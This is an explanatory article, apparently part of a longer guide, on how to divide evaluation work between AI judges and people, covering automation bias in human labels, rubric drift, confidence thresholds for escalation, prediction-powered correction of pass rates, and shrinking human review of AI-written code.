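Xu and colleagues got a somewhat better result when they showed people two candidate answers from GPT-5-mini on the questions where it was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the 37.7% for GPT-5-mini alone. It rose by 17.4 points on questions GPT-5-mini got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise wasn't significant. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from people accepting correct suggestions. People didn't become less accurate where GPT-5-mini was wrong,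 perhaps because they got so few questions right without help.

Xu and colleagues also split questions into smaller ones. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on fact lookup, though each dataset had only a few questions. It had no effect on the three deception datasets, where the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about and people could answer them without considering whether the AI assistant was deceiving the user.

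### Labels that follow the suggestion

Researchers measure an AI judge's accuracy against human labels, so it matters whether the labelers had seen the AI's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of such suggestions on 410 crowdworkers. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each excerpt, five people chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggested themes, either as text or already highlighted on screen.

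Workers took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers, but they did no better on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

Workers also followed the suggestions closely. The majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested when workers couldn't see the suggestions, and 81% to 87%, depending on the format, when they could. Workers found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

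GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had, even though the model hadn't changed. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. People identified "basing decisions on data" as a reason for getting vaccinated in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

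The assisted labels aren't necessarily worse. The task is subjective, the workers often disagreed without AI, and someone choosing among 20 themes may overlook one until they see it suggested. Experts might also be harder to influence than crowdworkers. But an F1 of 0.79 is poor evidence of GPT-4's accuracy, because workers used GPT-4's suggestions to make the labels it was scored against. A company has the same problem if it has staff approve an AI judge's verdicts and then reports how often they agreed with the judge.

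### Testing the help

One remedy is to have people record a verdict before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. Shi and colleagues propose it for their tasks but haven't tested it. Recording a verdict first takes longer, and some people may stick to a wrong one out of pride.

Recording people's verdicts both before and after they see the AI's advice also shows how the advice changed them. Suppose 100 items have known answers, and after seeing the advice, people change 12 wrong verdicts to right ones and 9 right verdicts to wrong ones. Accuracy rises by only three percentage points, even though 21 verdicts changed. The team could then look at what the nine harmful changes have in common and perhaps stop showing advice on that kind of item.

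If the AI judge can supply evidence, it makes sense to show people that evidence before its score. A person marking an essay could see the passages the judge flags as weak, decide how serious the problems are, and only then see the judge's mark. They can check the passages even if the judge's stated reasons aren't what led to its mark. But the selection of passages can still mislead them, because it leaves out any faults the judge missed.

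Most everyday work has no answer key, so a team can't directly measure how often people correct the AI. It can estimate this by planting errors in the work, as OpenAI's contractors did, and also in the AI's advice. If people see an AI critique that praises a calculation the team knows is wrong, the share who object is an estimate of q₀, at least for errors of that kind.

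## How is the work usually divided between AI and people?

Evaluation involves four jobs: writing the criteria, scoring the work, explaining each score and making the final decision. Teams that use AI judges usually divide these jobs in one of five ways:

| Arrangement | Writes the criteria | Scores | Explains | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric: people write it and the AI applies it | People | AI | AI | The AI's score stands |
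| Escalation: the AI passes on uncertain items | People | AI if confident, otherwise a person | Whoever scored | Whoever scored |
| Audit: people check a random sample | People | AI on every item, people on the sample | AI | AI on each item, but people correct the overall rate |
| Sign-off: the AI drafts and a person approves | People | AI proposes a score | AI, with the person's changes | The person |
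| Side by side: AI and people review separately | People | Both, or only the people | Both | Another person, such as an editor |

A team can combine these approaches. A company whose AI judge checks a customer-service chatbot might have its staff write the rubric, review the answers the judge scores with low confidence, and audit a few hundred of the others each month.

### Writing the rubric

A team writing a rubric for an AI judge has to know in advance which faults it will object to, but people often discover these only while grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automated evaluations. In the tool, GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and a language model then writes several checks for each criterion, either as short programs or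 as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

The sample task was to pick out the people, companies and other named things in 100 tweets. Two participants first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing some outputs, they wanted to require this only of most items. Others found new kinds of failure and wanted to add criteria for them. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

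People could also mean different things by the same criterion. All nine participants had a rule against hashtags in the output. One meant that the model shouldn't pick out Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted it to pick out Nike and drop the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and so matched only what the second person wanted.

A study of nine people doing one task can't show how common criteria drift is. But a stronger model wouldn't prevent it, because the participants were unsure what they wanted. One suggested that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. After changing a rubric, people also need to regrade the examples they marked under the old wording, or they will test the judge against a standard they no longer hold.

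*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a post on the University of New Hampshire's computer science site, proposes a finer division of labour, in which an expert lists the pieces of information a good answer to each question needs, called nuggets, and the AI judge only checks which of them the answer contains. For a question about returning a faulty kettle, the nuggets might be the 30-day limit, the need for a receipt and who pays the postage. The judge's explanation is then a list of points found and missing, which a reader can check quickly. However, the expert has to write a new list for every question, and the judge may overlook a false statement that no nugget covers.

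Another option is to divide the criteria between AI and people. A 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* compared AI judges with clinicians in grading clinical answers in Rwanda. The best judge matched the clinicians on 4 of 11 criteria, at about one seventy-fifth of the cost. A health service could let the judge score those four and leave the other seven to clinicians. If every criterion took a clinician equally long, this would cut the total cost by only a little over a third. The real saving would probably be smaller, since the clinician would still have to read the whole answer.

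### Setting an escalation threshold

In the routing studies described earlier, sending an AI judge's least confident verdicts to people raised overall accuracy by at most a point or two. Escalation can still be worthwhile if it limits how often the judge is wrong on the items it still decides. To do that, the team needs a confidence threshold and human labels to set it.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to choose the confidence threshold for accepting the judge's verdicts. The team sets α, the highest rate of disagreement with people that it will accept, and has people label a few hundred items. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the verdicts that meet the threshold disagree with the human labels and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops before the upper bound rises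 above α.

Suppose the team accepts 10% disagreement and has 500 labelled items. These invented results are for two of the thresholds, with an upper bound that should hold 90% of the time:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Items | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | about 9% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 26 | 8.7% | about 11% |

The team should choose 0.9. At 0.8, the observed rate is still below 10%, but with only 300 items the true rate could easily be higher.

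This caution makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of summaries, using 500 labelled items, 1,000 random splits of the data and a target of 90% agreement. The method met the target in 90.8% of runs, about as often as it should. When they chose GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the observed rate alone, they met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

The drawback is that the AI judges decided only 55.7% of the comparisons in the same test. Jung and colleagues' system tries a cheap model first, then stronger ones, and leaves the item undecided if none is confident enough. It doesn't send anything to people. A team that wanted a verdict on every item would have to add that step, with people grading about 4,400 of every 10,000 comparisons at this rate. Current judges are much stronger than GPT-4-turbo, so they may need less help.

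A judge whose confidence poorly predicts its errors will also decide very few items on its own. With the simpler rule, the small model Mistral 7B could decide only 5.6% of the comparisons. That is inconvenient, but better than a threshold that accepts its errors.

The guarantee is of agreement with the people who wrote the labels, so it is only as valuable as those labels. It also covers only the average over items like the labelled ones, so a judge could meet it overall and still do badly on one kind of item. If the chatbot starts answering questions about a new product, the team needs new labels.

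### Correcting a pass rate with a human sample

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat the AI judge's verdicts as the truth or try to improve them with methods such as repeated judging, without modelling the judge's errors. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that when a judge compares answers, its verdicts alone aren't enough to distinguish differences in quality from the judge's preference for certain presentation styles. Without trusted labels or a specially designed comparison, any correction depends on assumptions.

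A random sample graded by people gets around this. Suppose an AI judge checks 10,000 of the chatbot's answers and passes 82%. Staff also grade another 400 answers, chosen at random from the same source, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They pass 74% of these, and the judge passes 80%. The judge was 6 points too generous on the audited answers, so the team takes 6 points off the 82%:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the 10,000 + (people's rate − judge's rate on the 400)

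= 82% + (74% − 80%) = 76%

This method is called prediction-powered inference, after the 2023 paper *Prediction-Powered Inference* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. It needs no assumption about how good the judge is. The staff's 74% would also be a fair estimate, but the judge's figures suggest that the 400 answers were slightly worse than the rest, and the corrected rate adjusts for that.

The correction also reduces the uncertainty. Suppose the judge and the staff disagree on 10% of the audited answers. That is 40 answers, of which the judge passed 32 that the staff failed and failed 8 that the staff passed. The standard errors are:

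people alone: √(0.74 × 0.26 / 400) = 2.2 points

corrected rate: √((0.10 − 0.06²) / 400 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 10,000) = 1.6 points

The corrected rate is more precise because the staff's grades only have to measure the difference between the staff and the judge, which is zero for 90% of the answers. Without the judge, the staff would have to grade about 750 answers to get the same precision.

With a poor judge, the corrected estimate can be less precise than an estimate from the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore weights the judge's contribution, with a weight that falls towards zero if the judge is uninformative. This makes using the judge essentially never worse than ignoring it. In the example, the best weight is about 0.77, which gives an estimate of 75.5% with a standard error of 1.5 points.

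*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions make the method less useful but don't invalidate it, as long as the predictions are independent of the human sample. If the team used the 400 graded answers to improve the judge's instructions, it would need a new sample to measure the result.

### How much human grading can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. Write ρ for the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, an unbiased correction can make the human sample worth at most this many times its size:

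largest gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then showed that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge grades the model's answers correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. In that case, the judge can reduce the number of human labels the team needs by at most half.

A judge can have high agreement and still be of little use. Suppose a new model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge passes 81 of the correct answers and fails the other nine, but it fails only 4 of the 10 wrong ones. Its verdict is right 85% of the time, yet it fails more than twice as many correct answers as wrong ones. Here ρ² is only about 0.07, so using the judge helps at most as much as enlarging the human sample by 8%.

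The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to the chatbot example, where the judge agreed with the staff on 90% of the answers and only 74% were acceptable. Even so, the largest possible gain there is a factor of about 2.1. The limit rises for a better judge, reaching a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible gain with real models. It was below two on both MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and often well below two on MMLU. The only exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. When the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the gain was somewhat higher but still below two for the strongest models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the models used. The proof matters most to developers testing a new model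 that is better than any available judge. Larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

The saving in money is smaller still, because the judge also costs money. At the price ratio from Rwanda, where a human grade cost about 75 times as much as an AI one, judging all 10,400 chatbot answers would cost as much as about 140 human grades. Adding the 400 audited answers brings the total to 540, which is 28% less than the 750 needed for equally precise human grading. A team that only wants a pass rate may not need an AI judge, which is more useful when every answer needs its own verdict.

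The correction doesn't improve those individual verdicts. In the audit, the staff failed 32 of the 320 answers that the judge had passed. If that share holds in the main set, about 820 of the judge's 8,200 passes are wrong. The corrected rate doesn't identify them, and each one still comes with the judge's written reason for passing it.

### Reusing the sample for another model

Human grading is expensive, so a team might want to use one audit to correct the judge's verdicts on several chatbots. One method estimates two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes, which was 288 of 296, or 0.973, in the audit. Specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails, 72 of 104, or 0.692. Then:

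corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.820 + 0.692 − 1) / (0.973 + 0.692 − 1) = 0.77

For these figures, the threshold in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) is 92%. The judge's raw pass rate would be too high for a chatbot whose true pass rate is below that and too low for one above it, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

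A judge's error rates may differ from one model's answers to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) uses J for the denominator of the correction formula. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, and when it is small, any mistake in the estimates has a large effect on the result. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B judge answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics, J was almost the same for both (0.64 and 0.67), but on biology it was 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Correcting one model's score with the other's error rates could reverse the comparison, and in biology one such estimate put the worse model ahead with high confidence.

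The safe approach is to audit each model separately, at least until the team knows that the judge treats them alike. This requires much of the labelling that reuse was supposed to avoid.

### Signing off on AI drafts

In the sign-off arrangement, an AI system reads everything first and a person makes the decision. The organisers of the Ramanujan Challenge, a set of ten research-level problems in number theory, used it in 2026 to grade AI-assisted proofs. They received 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, describe the procedure:

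1. A script runs the code and records whether it works.
2. One AI agent summarises the written proof and lists possible problems, while another does the same for the code. Neither sees the other's material.
3. A third agent compares the summaries and lists contradictions between the proof and the code.
4. A mathematician reads the submission itself, with the AI's notes to hand, and rates each part as correct, partial or having major issues.

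The mathematicians graded in full and used the notes as a cross-check. Their task was easier when a proof was written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. They then only had to check that the definitions and the theorem matched the problem, that the code ran, and that it didn't assume anything it should have proved. Because the software checked the logic, they didn't have to trust an AI model's account of the proof.

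Sorani and colleagues also tested whether the notes helped AI judges working without people. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna graded the submissions to the eight main problems, with and without notes that each model had prepared. These are the combined results, in per cent:

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on code | 54.2 | 63.3 |
| Code wrongly rated correct | 23.6 | 11.7 |
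| Agreement with people on written proofs | 66.2 | 63.3 |
| Written proofs wrongly rated correct | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Correct written proofs given a lower rating | 28.4 | 35.8 |

The notes made the judges better at grading code, but a judge that rated all code "partial" would also have agreed with the people 54.2% of the time. On written proofs, the notes only made the judges stricter, so they accepted fewer bad proofs but rejected more good ones.

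The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Only one person graded each part of a submission, and for everything except Lean code, that person had seen AI notes made by the same procedure. Some of the agreement on code could therefore come from graders and judges reading similar lists of problems. But written proofs showed no gain, which suggests that this effect wasn't very strong.

### When there is too much to sign off

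The mathematicians had a fixed number of submissions, but AI tools in a software company can keep producing more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output. The study analyses 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

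The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with automated review:

| Share of all pull requests, % | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 68 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 84 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 21 |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50 | about 50 |

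People still reviewed more code than before. Very roughly, for every 100 changes in the early period there were 310 later, and people reviewed about 210 of those. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 100.

These shares cover all changes, not only those written by AI. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, but they drew slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to be merged into the main code after the first human review.

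The lighter review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that only undid an earlier one fell slightly, and authors weren't unusually likely to fix bugs soon after an AI-written change. Neither measure would detect undiscovered security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewers who approved a change without comment may also have read it carefully, but the records don't show whether they did.

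It is also only one company, and an unusually enthusiastic one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less dramatic results in open-source AI projects. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines of code did decline, which suggests reviewers were paying less attention.

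A sign-off rule therefore needs to limit the volume of human review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. Otherwise, the people responsible for the decision may approve whatever the AI tool has passed.

### Reviewing side by side

Side-by-side review, as in the AAAI trial, avoids that problem because the human reviewers do their own work regardless of what the AI system writes. They don't have to agree with the AI system, or it with them, so a fault that only one side found stays in the record.

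This arrangement saves no reviewing time, and the person who decides has more to read. It makes most sense when there is little work to review and a missed fault would have serious consequences, as with a contract or a safety report. It is probably not practical for 10,000 chatbot answers.

### Do the people add anything independent?

*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a companion to the New Hampshire post, objects that using one language model to check another is circular. The judge's instructions often resemble those that produced the answer, and the two models may have the same blind spots, so the scores can be high for no good reason. The post argues that better instructions can't fix this and the evaluation needs more human input.

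*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* criticises the common practice of showing people the judge's score and letting them correct it. The experiments on assistance found that people tend to follow what they are shown, so a team that uses these corrections to improve the judge trains it partly on its own mistakes.

Suppose the staff in the chatbot audit see the judge's verdicts before grading and, as a result, notice only half of its errors in each direction. They now disagree with it on 5% of the answers instead of 10%, and their pass rate rises from 74% to 77%. The corrected rate becomes 82% + (77% − 80%) = 79%, which is three points too high. Its standard error falls from 1.6 to 1.2 points, so the estimate looks more precise even though it is less accurate, and the team couldn't detect the problem from these figures.

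The objection is weaker when people grade first. Prediction-powered inference can then correct the pass rate even if the judge shares all the chatbot's blind spots, because the human labels don't depend on either. The claim that no instructions can fix a circular judge also seems too strong, because some judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The posts promote the nugget method, which their author's group develops. But their practical advice is sound: people should do the part of the work that needs their knowledge, and do it before they see the AI's answer.

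### How many people are enough?

Independent human labels can still be unreliable if only a few people provide them. Suppose 60% of all potential graders would object to a particular answer. The majority of a three-person panel would still accept it 35% of the time, and the majority of an 11-person panel would accept it 25% of the time. Adding graders reduces the error only slowly in a case like this, and a single majority label doesn't show how divided people are.

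The best number of raters per item depends on what the team wants to measure. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on five sets of human ratings of toxic, unsafe or offensive text. Measuring the spread of opinion generally takes more than ten raters per item, while the usual number is three to five. To check agreement with the majority, it is better to use a few raters per item and as many items as possible. About 1,000 ratings were often enough if the researchers divided them well between items and raters, but a much larger number could give unreliable results if they didn't.

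It is often impossible to assemble a large panel of experts. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI models on decisions that European executives face, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. The organisers also lose access to the original experts over time, so they can't easily add newer models to the comparison.

The standard error of 1.6 points in the chatbot audit accounts for chance in which 400 answers the staff graded, but not in which staff graded them. If the same two people graded all 400 and both were unusually strict, the corrected rate would be too low, and having them grade more answers wouldn't fix that. Having different people regrade 50 or 100 of the answers would give the team a rough idea of how much its result depends on who graded them.
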